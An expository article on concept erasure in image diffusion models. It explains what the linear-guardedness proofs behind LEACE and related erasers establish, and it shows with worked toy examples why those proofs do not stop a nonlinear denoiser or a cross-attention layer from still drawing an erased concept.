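# Do linear concept-erasure guarantees limit what an image generator draws?

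## How an image generator reads a prompt, and where a concept can be erased

Concept erasure techniques alter a trained neural network, or the vectors passing through it, so that a chosen concept stops having an effect. In an image generator, the concept might be a painter's style, nudity, or a kind of object such as a garbage truck. Some of these techniques come with a proof. The best-known proofs show that, after the edit, no linear predictor can detect the concept from the model's internal vectors. A linear predictor multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An image generator does much more than this with the vectors, so whether the proof also limits what it draws depends on how it uses them.

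### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2021) moved this process from pixels to a compressed version of the image. Its design underlies Stable Diffusion, the openly released family of models used in much of the research on erasure. The design has three parts. An autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands latents back into pictures. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Guided by those vectors, the denoiser, which in these models is a convolutional network called a U-Net, turns a noisy latent into a clean one.

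The software splits a prompt such as "an image of a cat in Van Gogh style" into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text encoder returns one vector per token. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger successor model with a second text encoder. Tokens affect one another inside the encoder, so the vectors for other words can also carry information about "Van Gogh".

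At each step t, the denoiser receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number and the token vectors, and predicts the noise. The sampler removes part of the predicted noise, and the process repeats. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into a picture. To train the denoiser, developers add a known amount of noise ε to the latent of a captioned image and adjust the network to lower the expected squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where y is the caption, τ(y) its token vectors and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. Training favors any use of the token vectors that lowers this error, whether linear or nonlinear.

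The token vectors enter through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes three sets of vectors with learned weight matrices:

Q = W_Q·φ(z_t),  K = W_K·τ(y),  V = W_V·τ(y)

The queries Q come from φ(z_t), the denoiser's current features, with one query for each position in the image. The keys K and values V come from the prompt, with one of each per token. The layer then outputs

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

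where d is the length of a query vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of image position and token. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so that at each position the weights on the tokens are positive and add up to 1. What the position receives is the weighted average of the value vectors.

Keys and values are linear functions of the token vectors, but this step makes the weights that combine the values nonlinear. For example, if one position has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, the first token gets about 79% of the weight, and doubling its score to 4 raises that only to about 96%. In Stable Diffusion, such layers sit at image resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, with nonlinear layers between them, and the whole network runs again at every denoising step.

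Sampling usually exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition c with an empty token ∅ in a random share of training examples. When generating, they combine the two predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z_t, c) − w·ε(z_t, ∅)

With s = 1 + w, this is the same as ε(z_t, ∅) + s·[ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]. The formula starts from the unconditional prediction and moves toward the conditional one, overshooting it when s is above 1. Rombach and colleagues report that on captions from the MS-COCO dataset, guidance with s = 1.5 cut their model's Fréchet inception distance from 23.31 to 12.63. This distance measures how far generated images differ from real ones. For their showcase pictures they used s = 10. Guidance matters for erasure because it also multiplies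 any difference an edit leaves between the edited prompt and the empty one.

### What "erasing a concept" means

The concept label Z is 1 if an input expresses the concept and 0 if it does not. The embedding X is the vector, or list of vectors, that a model uses to represent a prompt or an intermediate state. An eraser is a function applied to X to remove information about Z.

Researchers use two instruments to measure whether an eraser has worked. A probe is a classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they carry the concept label. A linear probe scores an embedding by a weighted sum of its entries. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also respond to products, thresholds and other combinations of entries. A concept detector is a classifier or a human judge that decides whether the finished image shows the concept. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in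 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) give the common measure as the share of generated images in which a pretrained classifier still finds the concept. They call it the erasure success rate, although a lower value means better erasure. Its accuracy depends on the classifier, which can make mistakes.

Concept erasure began with embeddings, as a way to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender or race. INLP (2020) repeatedly projects out directions that predict the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) later derived a closed-form method in *LEACE*. In this work, erasing a concept means making it unpredictable from the embeddings.

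Researchers working on image models also began removing directions, at first partly for the same reason. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work that reduced social bias by projecting biased directions out of the text embedding. But most erasure methods for image generators grew out of model editing and fine-tuning, and their developers define success by the model's output. Gandikota and colleagues define erasing a concept as preventing the model from generating it. "Erasing a concept" can therefore mean removing it from a representation or keeping it out of the generated images, and it is easy to mistake a proof of the first for assurance of the second.

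### Where a linear edit goes

The simplest linear eraser needs one direction. Collect embeddings with and without the concept, subtract the mean of the second group from the mean of the first, scale the difference to length 1 and call it s. The eraser maps each embedding x to

x − β·⟨x, s⟩·s

where ⟨x, s⟩ measures how far x extends along s, and β is the erasure strength. At β = 1 the component along s disappears; between 0 and 1 part of it stays; at β = 2 it changes sign. Researchers who steer language models had been using this subtraction as a rule of thumb. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that for embeddings with mean zero and identity covariance the version with β = 1 coincides with LEACE, and so has the same linear guarantee. Real embeddings rarely have that covariance, and the general formula corrects for it.

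An edit of this sort can act at three places in the pipeline.

An eraser can edit the **prompt embedding**, changing the token vectors before the denoiser receives them. Kim and Qi describe one such method, SAFREE, which projects CLIP text embeddings away from a subspace associated with unwanted content and adds an adaptive step. The edit doesn't change the denoiser's weights, and every cross-attention layer receives the same altered vectors.

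**The key and value weights.** Here the text encoder stays as it was and the matrices W_K and W_V change. Gandikota and colleagues choose a new matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W·c_i − W_old·c_i*‖² + Σ ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. It pulls the output for an artist's name, c_i, towards the output that the old matrix gave for a harmless substitute, c_i*, such as "art". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve and keeps their outputs close to the old ones. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a related iterative method that produces a sparse weight matrix. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) instead project only the values, because they reason that values determine what prompt information reaches the image features. They leave the keys, which determine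 where in the image that information arrives, unedited.

If an eraser sends x to Px, then W(Px) = (WP)x, so a linear edit of the prompt embedding is also an edit of W_K and W_V. Not every edit of W_K and W_V can be written as a linear edit of the embedding, however. A linear edit also does not automatically carry the linear guarantee. The least-squares fit of Gandikota and colleagues controls the outputs for the concepts on its two lists, but it places no condition on the average embedding of all prompts that express the concept being erased.

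Gaintseva and colleagues edit the output of every cross-attention layer at every image position, in SDXL and in another diffusion model, SANA. To compute the edit, they estimate the overall covariance from a sample of 50,000 and the relation between embeddings and concept from a sample of 1,000. Here the embedding X is a vector for a patch of a half-finished image, after the softmax has mixed the tokens, so a guarantee proved for X concerns the statistics of those patches, not of the prompts.

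An edit at the attention outputs can also be folded into the model's weights, so it adds no computation at generation time. Folding also leaves no separate step for a user to delete. When weights are public, a user can remove a separate filtering step from the code, and Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, favour changes inside the model for that reason. They also note that evaluations of training-based erasure have mostly used U-Net models. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity pass text features through a narrow projection layer between the text encoder and the image-generating network. Kumar and colleagues replace that layer with a sparse nonlinear module and switch off the features tied to the concept, so their edit is not linear like the ones above.

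### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who has run an eraser might claim any of the following:

- (a) No linear predictor of the concept label gains from the erased embedding: none has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess.
- (b) No predictor of any kind gains from it. The erased embedding has the same distribution whether or not the concept was present.
- (c) The generator does not draw the concept.

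Claim (b) implies (a), since linear predictors are predictors, but neither implies (c) or follows from it. If an editor changes W_K and W_V so that "Van Gogh" yields generic paintings, (c) holds. The text encoder is unchanged, though, so a linear probe on the prompt embedding will still detect the painter's name, and (a) fails there. If instead (b) holds for horses at the prompt embedding, and the prompt reaches the denoiser by no other route, images will contain horses equally often whether or not the prompt asked for one. That rate may still be above zero, because a generator may draw a horse under a cowboy even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

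The question is whether (a) implies (c). This hardly arose for the original purpose of concept erasure. If a bank scores loan applicants with a linear model trained on embeddings that satisfy (a) for gender, the guarantee covers that model. For a prompt embedding, the guarantee still covers only linear predictors, but the image generator processes the embedding with a deep network that has a softmax in every cross-attention layer.

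Claims about safety and copyright need (c) because the harm they address is in the picture. Gandikota and colleagues cite lawsuits alleging that Stable Diffusion and similar models infringe on artistic styles, and they include nude and violent images among the outputs to prevent. Plaintiffs, parents and content moderators judge the pictures, so it doesn't help them to know that a logistic regression cannot detect the concept in the model's vectors. Kim and Qi accordingly define the goal as a model that does not produce an image typical of the erased concept when a prompt names it. They add that small changes to a prompt can bring erased concepts back, so an assurance that covers only ordinary wording would be weak.

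There is a reasonable argument that (a) could still help. Belrose and colleagues note that a model's output cannot contain more information about Z than the vectors from which the model computes it. They reason that if no classifier in some family can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, at least if that family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are much less expressive than a diffusion model's denoiser. But Belrose and colleagues also cite evidence from interpretability research that networks can usefully be described as storing features in linear subspaces, in which case fundamentally nonlinear erasers may be unnecessary. If denoisers relied only on features stored this way, an edit that removes those features could also remove the drawn concept, but linear guardedness does not show that denoisers work this way.

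## What the linear guarantee proves, and under which conditions

Claim (a), that no linear predictor gains from the erased embedding, has a complete and short proof. Its only condition on the embeddings is that those with the concept and those without it have the same average. Linear erasure began before researchers identified this condition. Bolukbasi and colleagues pioneered it in 2016 by removing directions derived from the differences between gendered word pairs such as "he" and "she". Later researchers trained classifiers to find the directions and more classifiers to check the result.

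### INLP and RLACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP (iterative nullspace projection) to hide attributes such as gender from the last layer of a text classifier. That layer is linear, so it was enough to hide the attribute from linear predictors. For a concept with two values, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the embeddings. It has a weight vector w and scores an embedding by w·x.
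2. Project every embedding onto the null space of w, which is the set of vectors with w·x = 0. The projection is x − (w·x)w/‖w‖². The classifier now gives every embedding the same score and is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings. If it beats guessing the more common class, project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats that guess. The product of all the projections is the eraser.

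Each round removes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each predict part of the label. On GloVe, a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. For short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

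Two years later, an overlapping team found that one direction was enough. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up erasure as a game between a linear predictor θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(z_n, θ·Px_n)

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss on the n-th example. The predictor's weights are chosen to lower the total loss and the projection is chosen to raise it, so at the solution even the best linear predictor has a high loss. In linear regression, the exact solution is to remove the single direction given by the covariance between embedding and label. INLP instead starts by removing the direction given by the best predictor's weights. This generally leaves some of the covariance in place, so INLP needs more rounds.

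There is no such formula for logistic regression. The set of projection matrices is not convex, since the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, RLACE, therefore searches over all weighted averages of projections. It alternates small steps in θ and P, and after each pair of steps it moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix.

A linear classifier recovered gender from frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies with 99.3% accuracy. RLACE cut this to 52.5% by removing one direction, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy on professions barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. A hundred rounds reduced it to 53.2%, but also reduced accuracy on professions to 71.9%.

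*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) only had to project out the difference between the two class means, with no search. Further rounds of INLP improved some word-similarity scores, but random projections improved them about as much, so the extra rounds were probably not removing subtler traces of gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of small grey face photographs, removing one direction per concept. Linear classifiers then scored less than one percentage point above always guessing the majority class. For "smile", the edit blurred the area around the mouth. For "glasses", it put something like sunglasses on every face, so a linear classifier could no longer tell who had originally worn glasses. They add that erasure need not have this effect, and the experiment involved no image generator. Still, the linear property concerns the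 difference between inputs with and without the concept, and adding the concept to every input can remove that difference just as deleting it can.

### What linear guardedness means

*LEACE* defines the property through losses. A linear predictor assigns the score b + a·x to an embedding x, and a loss function L(score, z) measures how bad that score is when the true label is z. The loss can be any non-negative function that is convex in the score, meaning the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. Squared error and the log loss of logistic regression both qualify. The benchmark is the lowest expected loss a constant score can reach. Under log loss, this is about 0.693 if half of inputs express the concept and about 0.325 if a tenth do.

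The embedding X linearly guards Z if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has an expected loss below the benchmark. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses the gap in loss between the best constant predictor and the best probe to score how strongly a representation encodes a concept, and uses LEACE as the eraser in its method.

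Belrose and colleagues prove that five conditions are equivalent, provided that X has a finite mean and every class has positive probability:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, the best constant is at least as good as any linear predictor.
3. The mean of X is the same in every class.
4. Every component of X has zero covariance with Z.
5. Every linear classifier on X shows "statistical parity" with respect to Z.

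For a binary concept with frequency p, the third and fourth conditions are equivalent because Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. The covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal.

The same fact explains why removing one direction was enough. If an eraser maps x to Px + b, the output's covariance with Z is P·Cov(X, Z), so the output is linearly guarded if and only if P sends Cov(X, Z) to zero. For a binary concept, this covariance is a single vector, so P needs to remove only one direction, however many a classifier could have used. For a concept with k categories, P needs to remove at most k − 1. Projecting out the difference in means therefore already satisfied the guarantee, although the method's developers hadn't proved it.

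### The proof

Suppose the class means are equal, and call their common value μ. Take any linear predictor b + a·x and any convex loss L, and look first at the inputs with label z. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to the scores in this class, it gives

E[L(b + a·X, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[b + a·X | Z = z], z)

The score is linear in X, so the average score is the score of the average embedding, and the right-hand side equals L(b + a·μ_z, z). The means are equal, so this is L(b + a·μ, z), with the same number b + a·μ in every class. Averaging over the classes gives

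E[L(b + a·X, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + a·μ, Z)]

The right side is the expected loss of a predictor that always outputs b + a·μ. That predictor is constant, so its loss, and therefore the linear predictor's loss, is no lower than the benchmark.

In the proof, convexity gives the inequality, linearity allows the average to be moved inside the score, and equal means make the result a constant. A predictor that squares or multiplies entries of X isn't linear, so the second step fails. This is why Ravfogel and colleagues advise feeding linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers.

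The converse, that guardedness forces the means to be equal, follows from log loss alone. The best constant predictor assigns every input the probability p and has weights a = 0. The gradient of the log loss with respect to a at that point is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance were not zero, moving a slightly in its direction would lower the loss, and a linear predictor would beat the best constant, contradicting guardedness.

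### The LEACE formula

Many erasers satisfy P·Cov(X, Z) = 0, including the one that maps everything to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least on average. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of X and c for Cov(X, Z), and let W = Σ^(−1/2) be the matrix that "whitens" the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺·P_{Wc}·W·(x − E[X])

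where W⁺ is the inverse of W (a pseudoinverse if Σ is singular) and P_{Wc} is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc. From right to left, the formula centres the embedding, whitens it, takes the part that lies along the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from x. For a single binary label it simplifies to

r(x) = x − c·[cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

If Σ is the identity and the mean is zero, this is the subtraction x − ⟨x, s⟩s from the previous section. The eraser needs labels only during fitting. It then applies the same edit to every embedding, including those that never expressed the concept.

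A two-dimensional example illustrates the formula. Two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each has covariance [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The label is coded as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which affects only the scale of c. Across both classes, X has mean zero, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and c = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate covaries with the label.

The inverse of Σ is ⅓·[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so cᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 2/3. The ratio in the formula becomes x₁ − x₂/2, and LEACE subtracts it from the first coordinate:

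(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂, so the mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An orthogonal projection would set x₁ to zero, for a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE changes the data less because x₂ helps predict x₁ but has no covariance with the label. INLP does worse on the same data. If its classifier is a least-squares fit, the first round removes the direction (2, −1) but leaves some covariance with the label, and the second round removes the only remaining dimension.

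| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Covariance with Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | 1.2 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | (0, 0) |

An eraser that uses each input's label can remove the concept with an even smaller change. Belrose and colleagues also derive this version. Here it would shift each class by its own mean, giving a mean squared change of 1.

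LEACE's projection is oblique, so unlike an orthogonal projection it can lengthen vectors. In the example, it turns (0, 2) into (1, 2). When Belrose and colleagues applied it at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They solved this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from rising. The linear guarantee still holds for the mixture, because both projections send c to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

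### Early evidence from language models

In a 2023 experiment reported in *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on, 18 in all) from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

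The experiment's apparent result also depended on the eraser. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, whereas with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. An eraser that deletes hundreds of dimensions harms a model in ways that have little to do with the concept.

They also erased part of speech from the input to every layer of larger models, which they call concept scrubbing. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. So a deep nonlinear network can depend heavily on information that a linear edit removes, which gives some support for using linear edits on image generators. But SAL, an orthogonal method with the same linear guarantee, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency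 (2.90). Edits that satisfy the same theorem can therefore affect the model's output very differently. Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues left tests on narrower ones to future work.

### The guarantee covers one population

Equal means are a property of a distribution of inputs, but a developer has only a sample from it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it and does not automatically extend to unseen data. A logistic probe trained and tested on the fitting data will do no better than chance for any concept, so that test provides no evidence about new inputs.

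Sampling error can be large when embeddings have many dimensions. With 500 examples in each class, the estimated difference in means is off by about 6% of a standard deviation in each coordinate. Over a thousand uncorrelated coordinates, these errors form a vector about two standard deviations long. If the true difference in means is larger than that, most of the error remains after the projection as a real gap between the classes on new data, and a new linear probe trained on enough examples could detect it.

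More data will not help if users' inputs differ from the sample. Ravfogel and colleagues list this as a limitation of INLP, which assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, a condition they call hard to achieve in practice. With LEACE, if the class means in a new population differ by d, the erased means differ by P·d, which is zero only if d lies along the direction that P removes. In the worked example, if new inputs have class means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), LEACE maps these to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and a linear predictor can separate the classes again. An eraser fitted to short captions that name Van Gogh may fail in the same way on long prompts, or on prompts that describe his brushwork without naming him.

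Erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to every later layer, which can create a new population of activations there. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit their erasers in order, computing each one from activations that the earlier erasers have already altered. An edit to several cross-attention layers of an image generator needs the same sequential fitting for the guarantee to hold at each of them.

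The guarantee also doesn't extend to subgroups of the population. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues note that a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among the nurses in it. They therefore trained each round's classifier on members of a single, randomly chosen profession. LEACE has no such step, and its results on biographies show the effect. Before erasure, the rates at which a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions differed by 0.198 on average. Erasure cut this gap to 0.084, but when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. The gap compares men and women within the same profession, so giving men and women equal means over all biographies doesn't limit it. A paper by He and colleagues studies this kind of leakage directly.

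### Low loss and correct answers are different things

Jensen's inequality also requires a convex loss, and the number of mistakes is not convex. A prediction is right or wrong depending only on which side of a threshold its score falls, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1 instead of rising smoothly. An embedding can therefore satisfy the theorem and still allow a linear rule to identify the concept most of the time.

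Let X be a single number. When the concept is present (Z = 1), X is −1 with probability 90% and +9 with probability 10%. When it is absent (Z = 0), X is +1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%. Both class means are zero:

0.9·(−1) + 0.1·9 = 0  and  0.9·1 + 0.1·(−9) = 0

So X linearly guards Z, but the rule "the concept is present if X is negative" still classifies 90% of each class correctly.

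Using this rule does not improve log loss, because its rare mistakes are large. Suppose that the classes are equally common and the predictor's score is −0.1·X. The score leans slightly towards the right class 90% of the time, and nine times as far towards the wrong class the other 10%. Its expected log loss is 0.704, slightly more than the 0.693 from a constant guess. Logistic regression would therefore give X a weight of zero, which would make the concept appear to be gone, but anyone who chose a threshold by counting mistakes would find it. The theorem also allows accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if the rare values are ±99 with probability 1%, the means are still zero and the sign is right 99% of the time.

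The example depends on the two classes being skewed in opposite directions. If the erased classes had the same bell-shaped distribution, equal means would make every threshold useless. An eraser that only equalises means does not ensure that the classes have the same distribution.

Equal class means also do not force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5, as He and colleagues observe. AUROC, a common measure of probe performance, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 indicates no information. In the example above, the score −X has an AUROC of 0.81.

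*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also discusses the difference between loss and accuracy, using a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half on balanced data. Its log loss is almost that of a constant guess, but it is never wrong. This isn't a decisive case against linear guardedness, because a linear classifier of that kind could bring its loss close to zero by multiplying its weights by a large number, so the embedding was not guarded to begin with. That objection doesn't apply to the numerical example, where every nonzero weight makes the loss worse.

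They then define guardedness by accuracy, much as *Null It Out* had done, requiring that no linear classifier beat the best constant guess by more than ε. When the two classes are equally common, the shares of each class that any binary linear classifier labels positive can therefore differ by at most 2ε. The 90% rule shows that the loss-based guarantee gives no such bound.

Neither the accuracy definition nor the log-loss definition implies the other. The accuracy definition can miss information about concepts that few prompts mention. Suppose a tenth of inputs express the concept, and a feature equals 1 for 60% of them and for 40% of the rest. The means differ, so a classifier can use the feature to lower its log loss. But no classifier that uses only this feature makes fewer mistakes than one that always answers "absent".

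This also affects how to read the fifth condition in *LEACE*, that every linear classifier shows statistical parity. In everyday discussions of fairness, parity is about decisions, such as whether a bank approves the same share of men and women. In the appendix that proves the condition, parity means that the raw score b + a·x has the same average in every class. In the example, the score −X averages zero in both classes, but 90% of one class and 10% of the other score above zero. A bank that erased gender with LEACE could likewise have a linear model that gives men and women the same average score, and still approve them at very different rates.

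## Why a nonlinear denoiser can escape the guarantee

All the leaks described so far came from linear scores, for instance from applying a threshold to one. A denoiser can also combine the entries of an embedding nonlinearly, and so can recover a linearly guarded concept without error, even when the embedding has only two numbers.

### Matching colours

Suppose every prompt asks for a person in a hat and a scarf, each either red or blue, and the concept to erase is whether the two match. Let a be +1 if the hat is red and −1 if it is blue, and define b the same way for the scarf. The two colours are independent, with red and blue equally likely. The embedding is X = (a, b), and the concept Z is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise.

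The outfit matches at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and clashes at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so X linearly guards Z before any edit. LEACE has no covariance to remove and returns every embedding unchanged.

But the expression

|a + b| − 1

equals +1 whenever the colours match and −1 whenever they clash. A neural network can compute it with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). As He and colleagues note, linear guardedness does not imply independence. Here claim (a) holds, and claim (b) fails as completely as it can.

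### A one-pixel image generator

The same example can be turned into a diffusion model. The image is a single pixel y, which is +1 for a matching outfit and −1 for a clashing one, so y = ab. The denoiser receives a, b and a noisy pixel x = y + σε, where σ is the noise level. Predicting the noise ε is equivalent to predicting y, since ε = (x − y)/σ.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of y given everything the denoiser receives. Because a and b determine y, that average is ab. The best denoiser therefore predicts the right pixel at every noise level, including pure noise, and has zero training loss. It needs only the two ReLU units above to compute ab from the prompt.

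Now restrict the denoiser to predictions that are affine in a and b:

f(x) + g(x)·a + h(x)·b

where f, g and h can be any functions of the noisy pixel. From pure noise, x says nothing about y. The quantities a, b and ab all have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other, so the expected squared error is 1 + f² + g² + h². The lowest error comes from setting all three functions to zero. The denoiser then predicts 0, the average of all images, whatever the prompt asked for.

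At lower noise levels, the best choice is still g = h = 0, with f(x) = tanh(x/σ²). This denoiser ignores the prompt and sharpens whatever signal is in the noisy pixel. When run step by step, it draws a matching outfit half the time, regardless of the prompt. So the linear guarantee limits this generator, provided the generator uses the prompt linearly.

The unrestricted denoiser escapes the limit without retraining. Developers usually fit an eraser to a finished model, whose denoiser was trained on unerased embeddings and may not be able to use altered ones. In this example the eraser alters nothing, so the denoiser works exactly as before.

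### Two tokens

Now suppose the embedding has one vector for "hat", which holds only a, and one for "scarf", which holds only b. Half of matching outfits and half of clashing outfits have a red hat, so the hat token is fully independent of Z. So is the scarf token, for the same reason. Each token therefore satisfies claim (b), which is stronger than anything LEACE guarantees.

An eraser that works token by token therefore has nothing to remove, even if it is perfect and nonlinear. The denoiser receives both tokens and can still compare them. Fitting LEACE to the combined list (a, b) doesn't help, because the class means of the pair are equal. To hide the match, an eraser would have to treat the pair jointly and change at least one token, for example by replacing the scarf's colour with a random one. That would make the pair independent of Z, but the user would no longer get the scarf they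 asked for. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures this kind of loss for nonlinear erasers.

Real text encoders mix information between words, and researchers have measured, in image generators, the traces of a concept that remain in the vectors for neighbouring words.

### What a softmax can recover

Cross-attention passes its scores through a softmax, and a softmax can break linear guardedness by itself. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* studies this for text classifiers. In its setup, a developer erases gender from the embeddings of biographies, trains a linear classifier on them for another task, such as predicting professions, and passes on only the predicted label. Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether a second classifier could recover gender from that label.

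"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves a reassuring result for classifiers with two possible outputs. It concerns simple predictors that check which side of a linear boundary an embedding lies on and output one of two fixed probabilities. If every such predictor gains less than ε of information about gender from the erased embedding, then every such predictor also gains less than ε from the classifier's decision, because that decision depends only on which side of a linear boundary the embedding lies. A predictor that sees only the decision can assign one probability to each side, or the same probability to both, so the classifier and predictor together are no more powerful than a single predictor that the condition already covers.

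LEACE does not guarantee that this condition holds. In the hat-and-scarf example, consider a linear classifier that answers "yes" when a + b is greater than 1, which happens only if both items are red. Every outfit it labels "yes" matches, but only a third of the outfits it labels "no" do. Someone who sees only the label can guess Z correctly 75% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't protect every embedding that satisfies claim (a), even when the classifier has only two outputs.

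With more outputs, a classifier can leak Z completely. Suppose it has four classes with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), their scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.5%, and by symmetry each of the other three points gives its own class the same probability. A second classifier can therefore use the predicted class to identify the embedding's quadrant and recover Z, which is "match" in two of the four quadrants. This is possible even though no single score has any covariance with Z, because comparing the scores is a nonlinear operation.

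Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions with one label each. For such data, there is a multiclass softmax classifier whose output labels let a second classifier recover Z almost perfectly.

They then tested it on BERT embeddings of biographies. After erasure with RLACE, linear classifiers predicted gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. The researchers then trained a softmax classifier and a second classifier together to recover gender, with 2 to 64 intermediate classes. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information.

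The classifiers in that test were adversaries, trained only to find gender. In a separate test with two outputs and 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict professions leaked much less about gender than adversarial ones. The experiments show that a small softmax network can use gender information that remains in erased embeddings, but they don't show that a network trained for another purpose will use it.

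For image generators, the evidence is even less direct. The softmax in these theorems is over classes for one embedding, while the softmax in cross-attention is over tokens and gives a weighted average of their value vectors, so the theorems don't carry over as stated. But it is easy to build a cross-attention layer that has the same effect.

Let the hat token be (a, 0) and the scarf token (0, b). Take the second coordinate of each token as its key and the first as its value. Both are linear functions of the token, as in Stable Diffusion. If the query is −2.2, the hat's score is 0 and the scarf's is −2.2b. The softmax gives the hat token a weight of about 0.9 if the scarf is red and 0.1 if it is blue. The hat's value is a and the scarf's is 0, so the layer outputs:

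| Hat | Scarf | Match? | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | yes | 0.9 |
| blue | blue | yes | −0.1 |
| red | blue | no | 0.1 |
| blue | red | no | −0.9 |

The output averages 0.4 for matching outfits and −0.4 for clashing ones, so a linear predictor can now use it to help predict whether an outfit matches. The scarf's colour sets the weight that multiplies the hat's colour, and the output is 0.5a + 0.4ab. The layer has created the product ab from two tokens that were each independent of the concept.

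Editing only the value weights, as Saha, Anguluri and Gaur do, has the same problem. Here the scarf's value is always zero, but its colour still affects the output through its key.

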